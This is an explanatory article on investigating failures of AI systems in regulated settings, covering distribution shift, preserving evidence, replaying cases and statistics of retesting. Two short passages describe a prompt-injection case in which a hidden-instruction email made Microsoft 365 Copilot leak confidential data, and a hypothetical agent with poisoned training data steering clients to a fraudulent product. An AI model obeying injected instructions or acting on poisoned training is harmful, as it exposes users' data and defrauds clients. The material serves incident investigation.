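# Investigating AI failures: telling random variation from systematic model failure and distribution shift

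## How AI failures differ from conventional software defects

In an AI failure investigation, an organisation works out why an AI system gave a wrong or harmful output and decides what to change. In medicine, drug manufacturing and other regulated industries, this work is part of the quality system, the documented procedures an organisation uses to control its product, investigate failures and correct their causes. The procedure for failures is called corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Staff look for the cause of a reported problem, remove it, and later check that the removal worked.

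Companies struggle with corrective and preventive action (CAPA) even for ordinary products. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports that CAPA deficiencies appear in about a fifth of the observations on Form 483, the list of objections that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors issue to device makers. A common shortcut is to add an inspection step. NSF, a standards and consulting body, considers this necessary but insufficient, because inspection catches defective items before they ship without reducing how often defects occur. It wants every CAPA that adds inspection to include at least one action that makes the failure less frequent. Applying this to an AI system requires knowing how often the system failed before the change.

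Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) works well on conventional software because a programming defect can be reproduced on demand, is in one place in the code, and disappears when a programmer corrects it there. If a dose calculator multiplies by the wrong constant, everyone who enters the same weight gets the same wrong dose, and one edit fixes the fault for all patients. Kayla Britt writes in *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (Med Device Online, 2026) that the CAPA process typically assumes "a dominant assignable cause", and that in a deterministic system the root cause and the point of correction are typically the same.

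In an example from drug manufacturing, an AI agent reviews batch records, which document how each batch of a drug was made, and passes only the exceptions to quality staff. It checks one result against a document that is current and approved, but for a different strength of the product. The result is outside the correct limit but within the limit for the other strength, so the agent raises no exception and the staff approve the record. A corrective and preventive action (CAPA) entry stating that the agent missed an excursion would be true but nearly useless, because it would identify neither the cause nor where to add a control. The fault might lie in how the agent retrieves documents, in how the company labels them, or in an approval step that gave the human reviewer no reason to look.

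### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety (the engineering of control systems that must work correctly to protect people from harm), divides failures into two classes. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, applies this definition of systematic failure to AI. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a specialist mailing list, Morgan (2018) called the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that hit a bit in memory.

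According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee chose to include random failures in failure-rate calculations but exclude systematic ones, reasoning that a change could fix a systematic failure permanently. Relays wear out, so an engineer estimates how often relays of a given type fail and adds a spare, but software does not wear out. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* concludes from two notes in IEC 61508 that every software failure is systematic. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 also covers only systematic errors in software, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

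The rule, read literally, also covers learned models. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) draws this conclusion for medical systems and likens biased training data and fragile models to classical software bugs, but notes that IEC 61508 does not explicitly address machine learning.

The conventional idea of a bug fits learned models poorly. A bug is a departure from a specification, but nobody specifies what a learned model should do in every case. The training data and the measure of error that training minimises take the place of a specification. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) illustrates the consequences with a very simple classifier. It measures one number for each object and labels the object "left" if the number is at or below a threshold z, and "right" if it is above. The measurements are normally distributed,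 with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L for left objects, and m_R and σ_R for right objects. The two distributions overlap, so the classifier mislabels a fraction 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L) of the left objects, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With means of −2 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and a threshold of 0, it mislabels about 2.3% of each group, even though the code is correct. If the two groups are equally common, this threshold is also the best one available, and moving it would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

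Braband and Schäbe conclude that failures of a learned component should count toward a system's limit on random dangerous failures. They call this a "key difference" from ordinary software, for which the safety standard IEC 61508 sets no allowable failure rate. The standard does set limits for safety functions as a whole. A function that acts on demand may fail dangerously in fewer than one in ten demands at the lowest of the four integrity levels, and in fewer than one in ten thousand at the strictest.

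Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures have causes in the design, and that techniques developed for randomly failing parts do not help find those causes. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that learned components fail in the same way as most programmed software, since their faults can only produce an incorrect output for some input. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques of IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings resist analysis, and that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial.

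Braband and Schäbe disagree with Khlaaf partly because they have different aims. Braband and Schäbe want to know whether a system is safe enough to release, which requires an error rate. Khlaaf wants to find out what is wrong with it, and a rate alone never identifies a cause. An investigator needs both. Treating every wrong output as a design defect would mean opening a CAPA for each of the errors that the manufacturer measured and accepted before release, while attributing every wrong output to chance would mean never opening one. Khlaaf's definition of a failure, taken from an international vocabulary of software engineering, includes a system's inability to perform "within specified limits". Those limits apply to each answer from the dose calculator, but the limit for a learned model is usually an error rate, so one wrong answer can be well within it.

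In programmed software, engineers usually design safeguards against separate risks so that they do not interfere with each other, and can test each on its own. In a learned model, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, data added to reduce one risk also affect how the model handles the others. A retrained model is in effect a new product, and fixing one error may bring back another.

### Two meanings of "random"

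An invented product makes the remaining terms concrete. A hospital tool examines chest X-rays and flags those that seem to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The tool is locked, meaning that nobody has changed it since release, and deterministic, meaning that the same image always produces the same output. Before release the manufacturer ran it on confirmed cases of collapsed lung and counted how many it failed to flag:

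| Type of scanner | Share of confirmed cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 5% |
| Portable | 20% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 8% |

The overall failure rate is the weighted average, 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 4% + 4% = 8%. Half of the misses therefore come from the fifth of cases that staff image at the bedside with portable scanners. The overall rate and the rates for each type of input form the validated baseline, against which the manufacturer compares later failures. Britt asks for such a baseline, broken down by type of failure and class of input. She cites draft European rules on AI in drug manufacturing that call for an uncertainty bound on each rate.

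When people call the errors of such a tool random, one thing they may mean is run-to-run variation, in which the same system gives different outputs for the same input. The X-ray tool doesn't vary this way, but a language model that samples its words does. The software around a model can also cause this variation, for example by retrieving different documents on different occasions.

Case-to-case variation is the chance fluctuation in the number of errors that comes from which cases happen to arrive, and the X-ray tool has a lot of it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that systematic software failures can still occur at random. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input, so the failure is systematic. But the inputs may well arrive at random, and then the failures occur at random too. The paper therefore rejects the common inference that statistics has no place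 in the analysis of software because software failures are systematic. Drawing balls from a bag works the same way. If 8 in every 100 balls are black, one handful of 50 may hold two black balls and the next six, even though no ball changes colour.

Much writing on AI safety confuses the two. The white paper on certified systems defines random error as the scatter in repeated measurements of the same thing, then describes all machine-learning models as stochastic and therefore subject to random error. The locked X-ray tool has no such scatter. Chance did affect which training sample the developers drew, which is why Braband and Schäbe rightly treat the learned parameters as random quantities, but it played no further part once the developers fixed those parameters. The Indian standard is more precise, noting that people often describe AI outputs as probabilistic even though the algorithm is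 deterministic.

In conventional software, an error that recurs when somebody repeats the input is a defect. Every miss by the X-ray tool will recur on the same image, including the misses expected from the 8% baseline, so investigators cannot use repeatability to distinguish an expected error from a new one.

### Common causes and special causes

Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before software. The American engineer Walter Shewhart, whose *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* appeared in 1931, observed that no process turns out identical items and asked when a difference is worth investigating. He called a process statistically controlled when past experience can be used to predict, within limits, how it will vary, so a controlled process need not be perfectly reproducible. In such a process many small causes act together and, in Shewhart's words, quoted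 by Britt, "no cause produces a predominating effect".

Quality engineers distinguish common-cause variation, which is part of a stable process and predicted by its baseline, from special-cause variation, a departure with a cause that an investigation can look for. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, apply this distinction to a hypothetical tool that forecasts blood pressure in hospital patients. If the manufacturer specifies that forecasts will fall within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, a larger error in one forecast out of twenty is common-cause variation. If the hospital then adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the guidelines change how a patient's medication history relates to later blood pressure, and the extra errors that result have a special cause. Control charts are the standard method for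 telling the two kinds of variation apart.

A process can be stable and still perform badly, so calling a failure "common cause" does not mean the model is sound. The X-ray tool misses one collapsed lung in five on portable images. The rate is stable and documented, so each such miss is common-cause variation. It is also a systematic model failure, which is a repeatable weakness of the model on an identifiable kind of input, whether or not the data have changed. ("Systematic model failure" is narrower than "systematic failure" in IEC 61508, which would include every miss the tool makes.) Britt similarly warns that faults in the data an organisation passes on to its AI system can look like chance variation when they are really predominating causes.

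### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers between validation and use. It is the special cause that distinguishes learned models from conventional software such as a dose calculator. Feng and colleagues equate special causes in clinical AI with distribution shift, but that is too narrow. A server that loses every tenth result would also be a special cause, even though it doesn't change the distribution.

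Write X for the input, here an X-ray image, and Y for the correct answer, collapsed lung or not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which images arrive. P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer once the image is given.

In an input shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the usual technical name, covariate shift, and gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The X-ray tool would face an input shift if a hospital started using portable scanners for more of its patients. Each image would still mean the same thing, but the tool handles some images better than others, so its overall miss rate could change.

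In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer or different probabilities for the possible answers. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) mention revised diagnostic thresholds for HbA1c in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, the consensus review of a working group at the British medicines regulator. HbA1c is a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, and a patient whose value lies between the old and new thresholds changes category even though nothing about the patient has changed.

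The joint distribution can also be written as P(Y) P(X|Y). In an outcome-rate shift, or label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, while the images typical of each answer, P(X|Y), stay the same. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on their images as it did before. This kind of shift also changes P(Y|X). Suppose a shadow on an image is ten times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it. If 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has about a 17% chance of having it; if 4% do, the chance is about 29%. When the disease becomes more common, an unchanged tool still misses the same share of true cases, because those cases look the same as before, but a larger share of its alarms is correct.

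A single failure can fit more than one definition of distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues list hardware and software faults among the causes of covariate shift, including a module that reports a temperature in Celsius to a system that assumes Fahrenheit. That fault also changes P(Y|X), because a reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a warm day. Rotalinti and colleagues define "target drift" as a change in P(Y) alone and include differing hospital definitions of sepsis as an example. But a new definition changes the correct answer for the same patient, so it is also a concept shift. An investigator who sees one of these terms in a supplier's report should ask which distribution the supplier measured.

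### Why "model drift" misleads

"Model drift" is the most common term for this problem and the least helpful, because it suggests that the model has changed. Feng and colleagues point out that locked models, which cannot change, still lose performance because patients, treatments and clinical habits change around them. They cite an emergency-department model for predicting hospital admission that did worse after COVID-19 arrived because the pandemic had altered inputs it relied on, such as respiratory rate and how patients reached the hospital.

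Rotalinti and colleagues use the term broadly. They class concept drift as a form of model drift, and under that heading they include both a revision of clinical guidelines and a manufacturer's change to its model's alarm threshold. The guideline revision happens outside the product, so an investigator who compares software versions and settings would find only the threshold change. "Performance drift" is a safer name for an observed decline in measured performance over time because it does not imply a cause.

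### Four rival explanations

One hospital now reports that the X-ray tool missed 9 of 50 confirmed collapsed lungs in a single month, or 18%. At the validated miss rate of 8%, the manufacturer would have expected 4 misses.

The hospital's excess misses that month may be expected random variation. In that case, the tool's miss rate is still 8%, and the 50 patients happened to include more images of the kind it has always missed.

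The tool may have a systematic model failure. Perhaps it has missed very small collapses at every hospital since its release, and nobody noticed because the validation study reported results by scanner and not by collapse size.

A distribution shift would mean the hospital's cases differ from those in the validation study. The hospital may use portable scanners more often, or its radiologists may have begun to confirm slight collapses they once left out of their reports.

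The model may have worked exactly as validated while a connected system failed. A connected system is anything outside the model that feeds it, runs it or acts on its output, such as a scanner, a data pipeline, the software that serves the results, or a member of staff who reads them. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a real case from breast screening in which a software update to the mammography equipment changed the images and tripled the rate at which women were recalled for further tests, although the AI model was unchanged. This was statistically a shift in the inputs, but it was also a change in a connected system, which a quality team would have found in the scanner's update history.

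The explanations can combine. Suppose the tool performs worse on portable images and the hospital uses portable scanners more than the validation sites did. Together, these can raise the hospital's miss rate above the validation baseline. Neither is enough alone, because the mix of scanners wouldn't matter if the tool performed equally well on both types, and the baseline already includes the weakness on portable images. Chance also raises or lowers the month's count, so 50 cases will seldom show the true size of a rise in the miss rate.

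## Preserving evidence and replaying the failed case

The nine missed collapsed lungs still have four possible explanations. To choose among them, an investigator needs to know which image the tool received, which software version it ran, and what it returned. Some of that information is lost within seconds, and some stays for years in files the hospital has no right to open. The investigator therefore saves whatever still exists before trying a replay, which means running the failed input again on the preserved version and configuration of the system.

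### What to save first

Investigators of computer crime work in an order of volatility. They collect whatever will vanish soonest, starting with the contents of a computer's memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers:

| Order | Evidence | Recovery after the failure |
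|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model, with its intermediate calculations | Almost never possible without special instruments already in place |
| 2 | Assembled context: everything the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Possible only if the serving software logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and calls to other software, while in transit | Possible only if a capture was running |
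| 4 | Working memory of the host computer | Possible in principle, with immature tools |
| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | Usually easy, if logging was on |
| 6 | Retrieval store: the documents the system can look up | Possible, but the documents keep changing |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory | Possible if the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights, the numbers that training produced | Easy for whoever holds them |
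| 9 | Training data and records of how the developer made the model | Usually possible only for the developer |

For a language model, the assembled context is often the most useful item on this list, because the answer depends on all of it and the user sees only part. In the drug-manufacturing case, an AI agent checked a batch result against the document for a different strength of the product. A log of the assembled context would show the wrong document. Without one, the investigator has to search a retrieval store that staff may have edited since. If staff correct the document's label and rerun the batch record, the agent may give the right answer, but nobody will know whether the label caused the mistake or the agent happened to retrieve a different document this time. It is better to copy the store before repairing anything. European law also restricts changes to a system before its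 provider has informed the authorities.

The X-ray tool has no retrieval store, so the hospital has less to save. It should keep each image as the model received it, after any resizing or contrast adjustment, because the copy in the hospital's archive may differ. It should also record the versions of the tool and the scanner software, the tool's alarm threshold, and the message the tool sent to the radiologist's worklist. It should keep all of this for the 41 collapsed lungs the tool flagged as well as the 9 it missed. If it keeps only the misses, it can count how many came from portable scanners, but it can't tell whether portable images were more common among them than among the cases the tool flagged.

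Other people also have to accept the copy as genuine. For files that no longer change, such as model weights, the holder can keep a record of who handled the file and compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. A retrieval store or an agent's memory is harder to preserve because the system keeps updating it. The best anyone can do is copy it at a known time and accept that the copy may already differ from what the model used.

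*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and share with investigators on request. The report should give the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, settings such as the random seed, links to public documentation, and the name and version of every tool the agent used. It can also include logs with personal information removed. The developer should keep the full, timestamped inputs and outputs of every component, a log of the changes in each new version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For example, if an agent bought the wrong item, the contents of the shopping cart may explain why.

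Suppliers keep most of this record for only a limited time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If a hospital took five weeks to notice a bad summary, the supplier could already have deleted its copy. Ezell and colleagues want developers to extend the period once an investigation looks necessary, and to keep logs longer from the start where agents do risky work such as helping with financial decisions. It is safer for a hospital to keep its own copy of every request and response, since it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

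### How access limits the conclusions

Many organisations that use AI did not build it and cannot inspect it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights and training records. With grey-box access, the investigator has the logs, instructions, retrieval store and configuration of the deployed system, but not the model. With black-box access, the investigator has only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside, such as response times. Real cases can fall between these levels, as an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the hidden instructions.

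Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate how access affects what an investigator can establish, using an invented financial adviser, a language-model agent that begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's supplier has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data. The advisory firm can use its logs to show that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. A regulator with only black-box access can show that the agent misbehaved repeatedly, but cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the supplier's findings as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low.

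Those grades are best read as upper limits. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that methods for tracing an output to particular training examples are approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. A supplier with full access can therefore still be wrong about the cause, and it may also have an interest in which cause is found. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a scaffold that nobody has yet tested on a set of real investigations.

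In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The two faults might need different repairs. Outsiders would need the model's logs and the details of the fix to judge whether the fix was adequate.

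The organisation that runs the system can usually collect the evidence that disappears fastest, provided it turned on logging beforehand. Weights and training data last much longer and often explain more, but the supplier normally keeps them. A hospital with good logs can therefore establish whether a connected system delivered the wrong input and compare failures across types of input, but it generally can't establish why the model handled an input badly.

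### When the supplier has changed the model

A replay requires the version of the model that failed. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, it can keep a copy. If it sends its data to a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier may update or retire that model without telling anyone, and the replay then tests a different system.

Replaying the failed case on an updated model gives a result that is hard to interpret. If the error does not recur, the update may have removed it, or the error may be rare in both versions. If it does recur, the new version has the weakness too, but the investigator still doesn't know how often the old one failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the model version, configuration, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. There is no standard way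 to provide such a record.

According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it offers a system_fingerprint field that helps them notice changes. If the fingerprint had changed, the hospital would at least know that its replay was not a fair one. The fingerprint would not bring the old version back, so before signing a contract, a buyer who may need to investigate failures should ask for a fixed version and for continued access to it after it is retired.

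### Why identical requests get different answers

Even with the right version, a language model may not repeat its answer. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. At zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, so the output should in theory always be the same, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

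The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose numbers look random but depend entirely on a starting value, the seed. An investigator who wants to reproduce a particular failure should reuse its seed. To measure how often the failure happens, the investigator should use a new seed for each run, because reusing one repeats the same draws. Either way, the investigator should use the same temperature as when the failure occurred. Lowering it to zero may make the answers more consistent, but it tests a setting that was never used for the patients' summaries.

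Reusing the seed works only if the model computes the same probabilities again, and they often differ slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for each token, so a different order of additions can slightly change its probabilities.

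*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the order varies mainly because of batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, and the size of the group affects how the software divides up each sum. The same request sent twice can therefore be calculated slightly differently, and the user can't see what else the server was handling. The order is commonly blamed on the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing their work in an unpredictable sequence. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU repeatedly gives exactly the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also makes the point that a calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still differ from one batch to another.

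Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model continues each from different text, so they can diverge further.

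The company then replaced the routines that depend on batch size with ones that add in a fixed order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is much stronger evidence for its explanation than the argument alone, although the test covered only one prompt and one model. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely available program for serving language models. An organisation that hosts its own model can therefore replay cases exactly if it accepts the extra computing time, but most customers of a hosted service don't have that option.

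Small numerical differences matter most when the leading candidate tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of GPU and several batch sizes, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. So an answer that changes between temperature-zero runs suggests that two continuations had similar probabilities at some point. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same set of tasks also varied between such runs, by double-digit percentages.

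Hardware adds to the differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found slightly more variation on one type of GPU than on another under the same settings, and less variation with larger batches. A large service routes requests among many servers, which may have different chips, software versions or even configuration errors, as Anthropic discovered in 2025. If the logs show which server handled the failed request, the investigator can send some of the replays there.

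Agents are also hard to replay because they act on things that change. If an investigator replays a purchase, the item might be sold out, or the agent might buy it again. The investigator can give the agent recorded tool responses instead of access to the live tools, but if the agent takes a different step this time, no recorded response will exist for it. The investigator then has to stop the replay or invent a response.

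### What a clean replay proves

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy that the note clearly states. The supplier reruns the same note 20 times. All 20 summaries include the allergy, so the supplier proposes to close the case as a one-off.

Let p be the probability that the model omits the allergy on any one run of this note. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k omissions in n runs follows the binomial formula:

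P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With no omissions, k is zero and the formula becomes (1 − p)^n. If the model omitted this allergy in 1% of summaries, the supplier would still have had an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no omissions in 20 replays.

| True omission rate | Chance of 20 clean replays | Chance of 300 clean replays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |
| 1% | 82% | 5% |
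| 5% | 36% | Under 0.001% |
| 20% | 1% | Practically zero |

Twenty replays can't show that the failure is rare, but they are still worth doing. They would almost certainly expose a model that drops the allergy one time in five, and that would be urgent to know.

After n clean replays, the investigator can calculate a 95% upper bound on the omission rate, which is the highest rate that would still give n clean replays 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 13.9% for 20 clean replays and just under 1% for 300.

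A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same numbers. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Three divided by 300 is 1%, and three divided by 20 is 15%, a little above the exact figure. The rule also gives the number of replays needed, so a hospital that wants to rule out an omission rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean replays. The rule applies only if every replay is clean. A single omission in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

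The original failure doesn't belong in this count. The investigator chose this note because its summary went wrong, so including that run would bias the estimate upward. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 notes, about ten will fail. For each of those ten, adding the original failure to 20 clean replays would give an estimated rate of nearly 5%, which is almost fifty times too high. The original run does prove that p is above zero.

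In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers took the less common path at the 103rd token. Someone who had run the prompt only 20 times would have had about an 85% chance of never seeing that path.

The formula also assumes that the replays are independent and resemble ordinary use. Three hundred requests sent together at night may share batch sizes that never occur on a busy morning. Some services store answers to repeated requests, so 300 replays could return the same stored answer 300 times. It helps to spread the replays over several days and across the hours when doctors use the summariser, and to turn off the storing of answers.

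The team also has to decide what counts as a failure. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* avoided this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. But a summary might name the wrong antibiotic, or mention "drug allergies" without saying which, and the team should decide how to count such cases before reading the results. Comparing texts word for word would not work, because it would also count harmless differences. The 80 versions of Feynman's life first disagreed over whether to write Queens or New York City, and Queens is in New York City.

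Even 300 clean replays of a single note give no upper bound on how often the model omits allergies from other patients' notes, where the wording may be less clear or the allergy may not appear until the fourth page.

### Fixing the number in advance

Repeating a test until the result is good can make almost any product pass. Drug laboratories got into trouble for doing this decades ago. If the summariser omitted the allergy half the time, someone who kept replaying the note would have a 97% chance of seeing the allergy appear within five attempts.

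When a laboratory's measurement of a drug falls outside the permitted range, regulators call the result out of specification. Sometimes the drug is fine and the measurement is wrong. BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) notes that if the limits are two standard deviations from the mean, about 5% of lots will fail by chance. Companies were tempted to reject fewer lots, and the most common abuse was to retest a sample until it passed.

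The US government sued one manufacturer over this and other practices. In February 1993, Judge Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* that a company must begin investigating before it retests. Retesting is proper if the investigation points to an analyst's mistake or is inconclusive. If the fault lies in the manufacturing, more testing does not remedy it, because the first result was genuine. The company's procedure must also set an end point for testing, and the company must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then.

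FDA had argued that a batch fails if a single test result fails, unless the company can invalidate that result. The judge called this position extreme. He left the number of retests to scientific judgment, but cited testimony that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome a failing result, while seven out of eight possibly could. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the court still found an injunction necessary and ordered Barr to complete its validation studies within a year.

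FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) adopts much of this approach and calls the abuse "testing into compliance". The laboratory should set the maximum number of retests in advance in a written procedure and must not change it in response to the results. If it finds no error in the original test, it has no scientific basis for discarding the failing result in favour of later passes, and it should report all the results. FDA also warns against averaging, which can hide failures. If the permitted range is 90% to 110% of the labelled strength, results of 80%, 85% and 105% average a passing 90%, although two of the three tests failed.

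An AI team can adopt most of these rules. Before the first replay, it should write down the version and settings, the number of runs, what counts as a failure, who will read the outputs, and what it will do if a run fails. It should then report every run, because "the summariser succeeded in 95% of replays" can hide the fact that it omitted a patient's allergy again in one of 20. Fixing the number of runs in advance also protects the supplier from a critic who keeps replaying until the failure recurs. If the true failure rate is 1%, that would take about 100 runs on average, and the critic could present the failure as if it had happened on the second attempt.

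A failing result means something different in drug testing than in summarisation, which limits the comparison. A drug laboratory measures a sample that has some true strength, so an analyst who spills part of the solution gets a wrong number for a good drug. A summariser's output is itself the product. A doctor received the summary without the allergy, and that is a real failure even if every replay includes it. The nearest equivalent to a laboratory error would be a faulty record, such as a log that attached the summary to the wrong note.

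The number of retests doesn't carry over either. FDA describes a batch that first measured 89.5%, below the lower limit of 90%, and then measured between 98.8% and 99.1% in seven retests. The company might reasonably release the batch if a full investigation found nothing wrong with the process and the batch's other tests agreed. Seven clean replays of the summariser would be far weaker evidence, since they leave an upper bound of 35% on the omission rate. Each drug measurement shows how far the batch is from failing, whereas each replay shows only whether the summary included the allergy. If the supplier can provide token probabilities, the investigator can recover some of that detail by checking how close the model came to omitting the allergy in the runs that passed.

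### Replaying a deterministic model

The X-ray tool is deterministic, so replaying an image 300 times gives no more information than replaying it once. The rule of three doesn't apply because a single image has no failure rate to estimate.

One replay can still separate a fault in a connected system from the other explanations. The hospital runs the nine missed images through the preserved version of the tool. If the tool now flags one of them, something was different on the day of the miss: the version, the threshold, the image that reached the model, or the path the result took to the radiologist. The saved records then help narrow down the cause. For instance, if the tool flags the archived image but misses the image as the model originally received it, the fault is somewhere between the archive and the model.

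If all nine misses recur, the model itself missed those images, so a lost message or a crashed server did not cause the failure. The scanner could still be at fault, because a change in its software would already have affected the saved images. Recurrence also does not show that a miss is new, since the misses within the 8% baseline recur too.

The investigator can also test the tool on copies of the image with small changes that don't alter the correct answer. Shifting the image by a few pixels, rotating it by one degree or slightly adjusting the brightness should not make a collapsed lung appear or disappear. If several of these changes turn the miss into a correct flag, the image was close to the tool's threshold, and the tool might have flagged the collapse in a slightly different exposure. If the tool misses every version, the miss is stable, and the investigator can try larger changes,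 one at a time, to find what the tool is reacting to. An obvious first change is to make a portable image resemble one from a fixed scanner. A radiologist should check that each altered image still shows the collapse.

The same method is useful for language models, alongside ordinary replays. Ezell and colleagues describe a pattern of failures in which a model handles a request properly in one form but badly in another with the same meaning, such as a different language. The hospital could move the allergy to another part of the note, or write "allergic to penicillin" instead of an abbreviation, and run each version the same number of times. If the omissions cluster in one version, the team can investigate its wording or layout as a possible cause, rather than attributing the omissions to chance.

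Small changes to an image can be abused as easily as repeated tests. Among 50 altered copies of an X-ray, the tool will often flag at least one, and a supplier could present that copy as proof that the tool can detect the collapse. The team should therefore choose the changes beforehand and report all the results. It also shouldn't count the 50 copies as 50 patients. If the tool flags 40 of them, the team learns only how it responds to slight variations of one image, and the hospital's miss rate for that month is still 9 out of 50.

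## Testing whether failures exceed the expected rate

Even if all nine misses recur on replay, the team doesn't know whether the X-ray tool's miss rate has risen. To find out, they have to compare the nine misses with the number the tool would normally make among this many patients.

### Turning a failure into a rate

A rate needs a numerator, a denominator, a baseline and a time window, and the team should choose all four without considering how alarming each choice makes the result.

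The numerator is the number of confirmed collapsed lungs that the tool did not flag. The hospital has to count them the way the manufacturer did in the validation study. If it counts images and the manufacturer counted patients, one patient with four X-rays in a night could add four misses. Counting images also violates the usual formulas' assumption that cases are independent, because images of the same lung are related.

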